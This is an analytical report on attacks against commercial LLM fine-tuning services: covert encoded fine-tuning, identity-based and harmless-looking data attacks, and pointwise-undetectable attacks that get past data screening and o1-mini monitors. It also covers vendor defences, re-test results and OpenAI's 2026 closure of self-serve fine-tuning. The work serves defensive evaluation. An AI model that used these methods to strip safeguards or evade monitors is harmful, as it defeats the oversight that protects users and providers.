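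Longer training time may be one reason for vendors not to adopt Antibody. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, it lengthened a fine-tuning job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours, and refusal training, which the provider does once, from 1 hour to 5.8. They call the extra time per job minimal in one part of the paper and "particularly concerning" in another, because it recurs for every customer. Surgery added only 0.05 hours to a 0.19-hour job. Nguyen and colleagues also leave reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI has sold alongside the ordinary kind, to future work, so a vendor that adopted Antibody today would still need another defence for those jobs.

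## Limits on who may fine-tune, and OpenAI's closure of its service

A provider that cannot rely on its checks can offer fine-tuning to fewer customers, or only for weaker models. Such limits work even against encoded data, because the provider doesn't need to understand files that strangers can't upload. They also shut out honest customers, who almost certainly far outnumber the hostile ones.

### What each limit deters and what it costs

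Approving customers one by one is the strictest limit, and OpenAI used it for GPT-4 from November 2023. OpenAI knows who its approved customers are and has contracts with them, so it can trace a harmful model to a company that has something to lose. This should deter nearly anyone who wants an anonymous tool for fraud. Approval helps less against an intruder who steals an approved company's login, and it does not help against carelessness, since a trusted partner's harmless data can weaken a model's refusals as much as a stranger's. Halawi and colleagues suggested reserving fine-tuning for trusted partners, but added that the provider should still monitor use.

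Customers excluded from fine-tuning miss out on the benefits that partners get. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, worked with OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4 for conversations about telecoms in Korean. According to AIwire (2024), the quality of its conversation summaries rose by 35%, and its satisfaction score was 4.5 out of 5, against 3.6 for the general GPT-4. These figures come from a success story and probably overstate the benefits of fine-tuning, but a smaller phone company could not even try it with GPT-4. OpenAI has also built custom models by arrangement, such as one on case law for Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. It says the organisations that succeed with a fully custom model often have millions of training examples.

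OpenAI could realistically vet every customer but not every model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that thousands of companies had trained hundreds of thousands of models on its self-serve GPT-3.5 service since August 2023. If that meant 5,000 companies and 300,000 models, vetting the companies at two hours each would take about six people a year, while vetting the models at one hour each would take about 175 people a year.

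An identity check is looser, because anyone who proves who they are gets in. It is most useful after the provider has closed an attacker's account, because the attacker can open another the next day unless the provider can recognise them. With the auditing agent's 56% detection rate, a permanent ban after the first detection would cut an attacker's chance of getting at least one of three jobs through from 82% to 44%. Stolen or borrowed documents weaken the ban, and some honest customers cannot or will not supply documents. OpenAI described no identity check in its launch post for GPT-4o fine-tuning or in its guide to supervised fine-tuning.

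OpenAI gives developers higher usage tiers, or levels of access, as they spend more. A provider could reserve fine-tuning for the upper tiers, so that an attacker would have to spend money and time first. OpenAI instead opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to all paid tiers, so a customer needed only to have paid something. Training cost $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words). If the insurer's 300 letters averaged 500 tokens each, one pass through them would cost $3.75. For the first month, OpenAI also gave every organisation a million free training tokens a day. Prices this low would deter few attackers, but a higher threshold would also exclude students and small firms.

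A provider can also keep its newest models out of the service. Halawi and colleagues proposed their limit only for models far more capable than the open ones, whose refusals anyone can already remove. Their covertly trained GPT-4 lost some of its ability when it worked in encoded text, but it still beat Llama 2 70B, then a leading open model, on a test of 1,172 questions. An attacker would therefore have gained abilities that no open model offered at the time. The limit restricts customers less than a full closure, since they can still train older models, but the provider has to keep raising the capability threshold as open models improve.

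There is some evidence that stronger models are also easier to corrupt. Bowen and colleagues trained 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on data that contained a small amount of harmful material. The larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. Commercial models may be much larger than these, so applying the trend to them is an extrapolation.

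Removing settings from the interface would achieve less. The attack by Halawi and colleagues required only uploading data and choosing the number of training passes through it, and a service can hardly offer fewer options. But they warned that giving customers more control over training could open new routes for attack.

### How the 2024 restriction lapsed

In June 2024, Halawi and colleagues reassured readers that nobody could launch their attack. This depended on OpenAI continuing to limit fine-tuning to trusted partners for every later model that could learn an encoding.

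The Center for AI Policy's *Researchers Find a New Covert Technique to 'Jailbreak' Language Models* (July 25, 2024) noted that the researchers had warned the labs and concluded that the specific attack was probably no longer possible. This was more confident than the evidence allowed, because the conclusion rested on the warning and not on a test. The article also said it was unclear how many of the possible defences the labs had adopted.

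On August 20, OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to everyone on a paid tier, after a couple of months of trials with a handful of trusted partners. It kept its limit on GPT-4 fine-tuning, but few new customers had reason to choose that model after that. In *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*, OpenAI recommended GPT-4o over GPT-4 as twice as fast, three times cheaper to train and more than ten times cheaper to use.

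OpenAI announced nothing about encoded data when it launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) lists only two defences, automated safety tests and usage monitoring, and OpenAI listed the same two when it later added fine-tuning with images. Halawi and colleagues had reported evading both defences two months before the GPT-4o fine-tuning launch.

OpenAI knew about the attack from the researchers, and its launch post thanks an Eric Wallace, a name shared by one of Halawi's co-authors. OpenAI may have built a defence against encoded data and not disclosed it, so that attackers could not study it. If so, the defence was incomplete, because the files that Egler and colleagues built with the 2024 encodings passed OpenAI's checks in 2025.

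An access limit is therefore a weak reason for researchers to consider publication safe. The vendor can drop the limit for commercial reasons at any time and does not have to warn the researchers.

### The timetable of the closure

In a forum thread from April 22, 2026, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?*, a customer asked when GPT-5 models would become available for fine-tuning. A reply said that OpenAI did not list them as supported but was not removing fine-tuning itself. On May 7, OpenAI told developers that it was winding down the fine-tuning service.

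| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| October 23, 2026 | Retirement date for seventeen older model versions, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| January 6, 2027 | No self-serve customer can start a new job |
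| January 14, 2027 | Retirement date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

The October list comes from Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), and the other dates come from OpenAI's deprecations page. A fine-tuned model keeps working until OpenAI retires its base model, so a customer who trains a copy of GPT-4.1 on January 5, the last day to do so, will have it for nine days.

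OpenAI announced the January retirements on October 14, 2026, three months ahead. On the same page, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It does not explain the shorter notice or say that the exception applies. Some developers may be able to keep a model after its retirement date by paying for dedicated capacity, which they have to arrange with OpenAI's sales team.

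The timetable sorts customers by how recently they used the service, which is a poor guide to whether they are trustworthy. An attacker who trained a model in the spring and kept using it can train more until January, while a research team that never had an account cannot begin. Stopping new jobs also leaves in place harmful models that passed the checks earlier. Until their base models retire, OpenAI can stop those only by finding them through monitoring or by testing them again.

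### OpenAI's reason

OpenAI gives no reason for the closure on its deprecations page, but it gave one in an email to developers, quoted in Sawers (2026), *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. Sawers wrote for Tessl, which sells tools for working with models without retraining them, but customers on OpenAI's forum also quote or refer to parts of the email. OpenAI does not mention safety in any of these notices, and there is no good basis for reading the closure as a response to the attacks.

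The stated reason fits the uses that OpenAI advertised in 2023, such as always answering in German or keeping to a brand voice. These uses no longer require fine-tuning if the ordinary model reliably follows written instructions. But use also fell partly because customers could fine-tune only older models, not the GPT-5 family.

Others have proposed other reasons for the closure. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, considers fine-tuning too expensive, risky and slow for vendors and users alike. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI systems, says a few firms with their own machine-learning teams train models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts and tools around the model. A forum participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guesses that OpenAI is short of computing power, and *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning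 availability* suggests that the company may be trying to save money, but neither offers evidence.

### What customers and researchers lose

One customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. After January 14 it largely will be, because the customer cannot run the model elsewhere. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but it does not come with fine-tuning. The insurer would have to describe its house style in the prompt and pay to send that description with every letter. If a customer had shortened its prompts by 90%, restoring them would make them ten times as long.

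Outside researchers lose their main way of checking OpenAI's defences. Bowen, Kazdan and Egler and their colleagues all ran their tests through the commercial service, and a team that wants to repeat them there after January 6 will not be able to start a job. This matters less while attackers face the same barrier, but it would matter more if OpenAI reopened the service or continued to train custom models for selected companies, because outsiders would have no recent results on how well its checks work with newer models. OpenAI's notices cover only the self-serve platform, so they do not rule out custom training.

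### Where customers can still fine-tune closed models

OpenAI's closure does not end fine-tuning of its models, because Microsoft sells them too. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, announced that current customers could keep training both models and presented Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform, as the only place to do so. Microsoft had already promised in 2025 to keep fine-tuned models running for a time after their base models retire, so a fine-tuned GPT-4o may last longer on Microsoft's platform than on OpenAI's. Microsoft applies its own data screening and pre-release test to these jobs, so a fix to OpenAI's service would not necessarily protect them.

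Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered fine-tuning of its Gemini models through its AI cloud platform, Vertex AI, and that Amazon still offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude through its equivalent, Bedrock. He does not say which versions, so these services may have excluded the strongest models.

| Seller | Models | Who can start a job | Information from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | Customers who were still active in July 2026, until January 6, 2027 | Late 2026 |
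| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Existing customers for these models | February 2026 |
| Google | Gemini, versions not stated | Enterprise customers | May 2026 |
| Amazon | Anthropic's Claude, versions not stated | Enterprise customers | May 2026 |

The table gives a minimum for Microsoft. According to a May 2026 copy of its guide, Microsoft still offered fine-tuning through Foundry to customers with an Azure subscription. It uses low-rank adaptation there, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Customers can use the same technique on open models, which are not affected when a vendor closes its fine-tuning service.

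Closing a fine-tuning service also leaves part of the encoding problem in place. Rivasseau (2026) reported in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that some newer models can follow encoded harmful requests without fine-tuning.

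## What re-tests found after the fixes

Vendors rarely announce changes to their fine-tuning checks, so outsiders can usually learn whether a change worked only by attacking the service again. They can test whether the reported attack still works, whether a modified version works, and whether other vendors' services stop either one. By 2025 OpenAI was stopping much of what researchers had reported in 2023, but new variants still got through, and Google's service accepted openly harmful training data.

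### Attacks that researchers had already reported

In early 2025, Kazdan and colleagues reported results for GPT-4o after training on several kinds of data. They tested it on 300 harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmfulness rate of GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 8.6% |
| Openly harmful examples | OpenAI blocked the job |
| Identity-based attack from 2023 | 1.3% |
| Ordinary harmless data | 4.3% |
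| The team's new variant | 57% |

In 2023, Qi and colleagues' identity-based attack, which used ten examples with no explicitly toxic content, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Harmless data alone did the same to GPT-4. Neither kind of data weakened GPT-4o's refusals. GPT-4o fulfilled about 26 of the 300 requests before training and about four after the identity-based attack.

The table's figures for the older attacks call for caution. Kazdan and colleagues built their own, larger version of the identity-based attack instead of rerunning the 2023 file. They also write that costs kept them from testing other attacks on commercial models, which contradicts their own results. They give the 1.3% figure a margin of error of 0.04 percentage points, although a test of 300 requests would normally have one of about 0.65 points. The figure for the new variant has none of these problems.

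The rebuilt identity-based attack worked on three small open models, with harmfulness rates of 49% to 73%. Its failure on GPT-4o was therefore probably due to the model or OpenAI's checks, rather than a mistake in rebuilding the attack.

Two later papers disagree about whether OpenAI had closed off the 2023 attacks. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, FAR AI, July 2025) reports that the attacks by Qi and colleagues and by an earlier FAR AI team no longer worked on current systems, but it gives no figures. In October, Egler and colleagues ran eight attacks through OpenAI's service, including the identity-based one, and confirmed that all eight made a model give harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If they ran the identity-based attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, both papers could be right, because OpenAI may check fine-tuning jobs for that older model less strictly.

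Differences in how teams test the finished model could also explain the disagreement. Egler and colleagues put their requests in the form each attack required, and found that some harmful models looked fairly safe without this step. A team that skips it when re-testing can conclude that an attack has been fixed when it still works.

Covert malicious fine-tuning still worked on GPT-4o almost a year after Halawi and colleagues had warned OpenAI. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried the attack with two of the 2024 encodings. OpenAI's screening flagged part of the harmful data in one encoding, but the team trained on the rest. Both fine-tuned models then correctly answered most of a set of harmful multiple-choice questions.

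The attack by Kazdan and colleagues also still worked after it was reported, on at least one of the models that Egler and colleagues used. They included it among their eight attacks and almost certainly ran it after Kazdan and colleagues' paper appeared, by which time OpenAI had already paid the bug bounty.

If an attack fails in a re-test, that doesn't prove the vendor fixed anything. Kazdan and colleagues tried covert malicious fine-tuning on three small open models, and it succeeded only 8% to 15% of the time, even though no vendor had defended these models. The models were probably too small to learn the encoding from the data they got.

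### What variants achieved

The new variant that scored 57% on GPT-4o used training data that looked harmless. Before trying it on commercial models, Kazdan and colleagues tested it on open models against a simple defence, in which the original model writes the first 15 tokens of every answer and the fine-tuned model writes the rest. They chose this defence because most attacks with harmless-looking data mainly change how an answer begins.

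| Attack, on three small open models | No defence | Original model starts the answer | Classifier filters the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-based attack from 2023 | 49–73% | 14–21% | 9–11% |
| The team's new variant | 35–66% | 29–60% | 31–47% |

The older attack was at least as strong as the new one on all three models without a defence, but the new attack was much stronger when either defence was in place. A vendor that tested these defences only against the attack it had heard about would have overestimated them.

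FAR AI found large differences between attack variants on OpenAI's own service. Murphy and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1, as Bowen and colleagues had, giving refusals 0. On GPT-4o, their simplest attack scored about 0.35, and a small change to it at least doubled that score. Their strongest variants scored 0.8 or more.

These variants were quick and cheap to run. Murphy and colleagues needed about ten minutes of an engineer's time to attack GPT-4.1, which was then OpenAI's newest fine-tunable model, and less than an hour in total including computation. Their fine-tuning jobs on commercial services cost $50 on average. The attacked models mostly kept their abilities. On 570 exam questions, three of the four OpenAI models scored about as well as before, and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse.

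### The same tests at other vendors

FAR AI ran the broadest comparison of vendors, in two rounds. It reported the first in *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a February post, and the second in the July paper. Both rounds used the same 0-to-1 scores, which are not harmfulness rates.

| Vendor | Screened the training data | February 2025 | July 2025, strongest attack |
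|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | GPT-4o: over 0.8 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini: near the maximum |
| Anthropic, through Amazon's cloud | Yes | Claude 3 Haiku: over 0.8 | Claude 3 Haiku: near the maximum |
| Google, through Vertex AI | No | Gemini 1.5 Pro: over 0.8 | Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash: near the maximum |

Before training, the models in the February round refused almost everything, and the highest score was 0.06, for Gemini. Afterwards, they refused very little.

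Google is the clearest case of a vendor that had not adopted a defence already in use elsewhere. OpenAI had blocked openly harmful training files since late 2023, at least for GPT-4, but more than a year later Google's fine-tuning API trained Gemini on 5,000 openly harmful examples.

Screening training files would have helped Google somewhat, even though determined attackers can get past a screen. In the July round, the team compared openly harmful files with the less obvious ones it needed to get past other vendors' screens. The openly harmful files scored about 0.5 higher on Gemini 1.5 Flash, though the gap varied between attacks, and 0.1 to 0.2 higher on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gap was smaller on Gemini 2.0 Flash because even the less obvious files corrupted it badly.

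Amazon's screening rejected a kind of data that OpenAI accepted, and it blocked some of the team's Claude fine-tuning jobs. The researchers then found other data that passed, so the stricter screening delayed them but did not stop them.

In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reported that Google and Anthropic both had safety mitigations for fine-tuning. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared companies' policies and ran no attacks. For Google, it cites a guide to the safety settings of the Gemini API, a separate service from Vertex AI. Murphy and colleagues warn that the two behave quite differently on safety. Google may have added a screen to Vertex AI after July, but this citation does not show that it did. By November, customers could also fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than any FAR AI tested.

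Google's service had another weakness that screening would not remove. Li and colleagues report that researchers used the training results Google gave customers to improve a different kind of attack on Gemini.

No vendor's reply to either FAR AI round is on record. In July, Murphy and colleagues wrote that they had shared their findings with "some affected companies" before publication, to give them time to add safeguards. They did not name the companies or report any changes. It is unclear whether Google, which had the most obvious fix available, was among them.

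In February, the team had also complained that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped its attacks on all three vendors. GPT-4o may have scored low for the older attacks because it was harder to corrupt with them than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were. Kazdan and colleagues suspected stricter moderation by OpenAI, but that should also have kept FAR AI's model from scoring above 0.8 in February.

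### The limit of checks on single items

Davies and colleagues argue that pointwise checks, a common type of defence, will fail no matter how good their classifiers become. These checks judge each training example, or each conversation with the finished model, on its own. Most data screening and use monitoring works this way, although a provider may then count the flags. Pointwise checks cannot detect harm that lies only in how the items combine, just as a bank clerk who compares each deposit with a limit cannot catch a customer who splits a large sum into small deposits.

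The argument can be put formally. Let *B* be all the items that a provider has to accept because honest customers also produce them, and let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the check flags item *x* and 0 if it does not. An attacker builds a set of items *D* entirely from *B*:

$$D \subseteq B \ \text{ and } \ c(x) = 0 \text{ for every } x \in B \quad \Rightarrow \quad \sum_{x \in D} c(x) = 0$$

The attacker's file gets no flags, just like an honest customer's file. If the provider made the check strict enough to flag part of *B*, it would reject items that honest customers need. Unlike encoded data, these items contain nothing for a stronger classifier to decode.

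This works only if an attacker can build a harmful set from *B*, and Davies and colleagues give two conditions for that. The provider must allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to classify or translate a threatening message. The model must also have several normal ways to answer the same kind of question. Both conditions are realistic. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly permit such translation and classification, which online forum moderators need, and language models naturally vary their wording.

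To test the argument, the team trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and asked it harmful multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation. OpenAI's checks did not block the training jobs. The team then added two monitors that used OpenAI's o1-mini model to look for policy violations and suspicious conversations. The table shows the share of questions that the model answered correctly without being blocked. Guessing among four options would score 25%.

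| Attack on GPT-4o | Explosives, no monitor | Explosives, both monitors | Copyright, no monitor | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise-undetectable, version 1 | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Pointwise-undetectable, version 2 | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Covert malicious fine-tuning, encoding 1 | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Covert malicious fine-tuning, encoding 2 | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |

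The monitors blocked about two-thirds to three-quarters of the encoded conversations. Davies and colleagues expect that a better prompt would have caught nearly all of them, since theirs never defined "suspicious". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decode the encoded requests, though it often failed to decode the answers. It therefore looks like stronger monitors can reduce covert malicious fine-tuning. The pointwise-undetectable attacks mostly evaded the monitors, and the team attributes the few flags to mistakes by the monitors.

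Halawi and colleagues expected a long contest, with attackers and defenders improving in turn. Davies and colleagues conclude that a defender who uses only pointwise checks cannot win it. The theory supports this conclusion as long as the two conditions hold.

The practical danger is much smaller. The authors do not consider their attack the most practical one available and do not think it raises the risk in the short term. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions, and they already had similar questions with known answers to train on. An answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, while a page of instructions carries thousands, so an attacker would need a great many requests to get the equivalent of a page and would leave a long record on the account.

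The argument does not apply to defences that look at more than one item at a time. Davies and colleagues list checks on groups of examples, tests of the finished model, probes of its internal activity, and changes to the training itself. They did not test any of these against their attack, though an experiment with GPT-4o mini suggested that attackers could make group checks harder. The argument also does not apply to auditing agents that read the whole training file, but Egler and colleagues did not include this attack among their eight attacks, so it is unknown whether an agent would notice it.

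The argument does not apply to two other defences, which the paper does not mention. A provider can examine an account's history, including earlier jobs and request patterns, and it can limit who may fine-tune at all.

### What a sound re-test needs

The published tests are hard to combine because each leaves out something that a reader needs to judge a fix.

A tester should start with the original data, then try a rebuilt version. If the vendor blocks only the exact file from the report, the fix probably just detects that file. If it blocks both, the fix is broader. Testing only one of them doesn't show which kind of fix the vendor made.

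The tester should also record the model's dated version and the date of the fine-tuning job, because a vendor can change its model and its checks separately. Most of the 2025 papers identify the attacked models only by a name such as GPT-4o when they describe their tests. Davies and colleagues come closest to doing this, giving a dated version of GPT-4o where they explain how they wrote the questions.

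If the fine-tuning job fails, the tester needs to know which check blocked it. If the job succeeds but the model refuses, as in the 1.3% result, the cause could be a filter, a more jailbreak-resistant model or requests in the wrong form.

A tester should also repeat the job, because OpenAI's decisions on similar files have varied. Even if a vendor blocks five attempts out of five, the attack could still succeed up to 45% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. Five attempts would cost $250 at FAR AI's average price.

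Re-testing with variants of the attack shows whether a fix covers the weakness or only the reported case. A re-test also needs harmless jobs, to measure how the fix affects honest customers, and these are its most expensive part. To be 95% confident that a vendor wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of harmless jobs, a tester needs to run about 300 of them with none blocked. At $50 each, they would cost $15,000, although smaller files would be cheaper. A vendor could estimate the same rate from its own records for almost nothing.

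| Test | Original data | Record of the check that blocked | Variants | Harmless jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI, December 2023 | Yes, the file from Zhan and colleagues | Data screening | Yes | Passed, no count |
| Kazdan and colleagues, February 2025 | No, its own versions | Only for openly harmful data | Yes | Passed, no count |
| Davies and colleagues, February 2025 | Rebuilt from the published method | Yes, including its own monitors | Yes | Single items only, for its own monitors |
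| Murphy and colleagues, July 2025 | Not stated for the 2023 attacks | Data screening, for some Claude jobs | Yes, several types | No count |
| Egler and colleagues, October 2025 | For some attacks | No job blocked | No, eight published attacks | Five, for its own auditor |

None of these tests measured how often OpenAI's own checks blocked harmless jobs. The harmless jobs that Egler and colleagues used had all passed those checks already, so their false-positive rate is for their own auditor. Without a rate for OpenAI's checks, nobody outside the company can tell whether it stopped the 2023 attacks by making the checks more accurate or just stricter.

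### Steady hardening or single repairs

One reading of the record is that OpenAI has steadily hardened its service. In 2023 its screening let openly harmful data through for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by 2025 it blocked such data for GPT-4o, so attackers now have to disguise it. In the test by Kazdan and colleagues, ordinary harmless data had also stopped weakening refusals.

On the second reading, OpenAI fixes the cases researchers report but not the underlying weakness. In 2023 it blocked the file from Zhan and colleagues while FAR AI's own attacks still worked. FAR AI published a successful attack on GPT-4o in 2024, and a year later the same family of attacks brought GPT-4.1 close to the maximum score. Attacking GPT-4.1 took no more than ten minutes of work, and it should have taken longer if the service as a whole had become harder to attack.

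Kazdan and colleagues' version of the identity-based attack is the best evidence against the strictest form of the second reading. They wrote their own data, so OpenAI could not have stopped the attack just by recognising the old file. Whatever protected GPT-4o worked against at least one rebuilt attack of a known type. OpenAI therefore most likely became good at stopping known types of attack, especially those with openly harmful data, but not much better at stopping new ones.

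The change of model could also explain the results credited here to OpenAI's checks. Researchers could separate the two effects by submitting the same 2023 file to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 on the same day, but only until OpenAI retires the older model. Google and Anthropic first appear in the published tests in 2025, so their record is too short to support either explanation.
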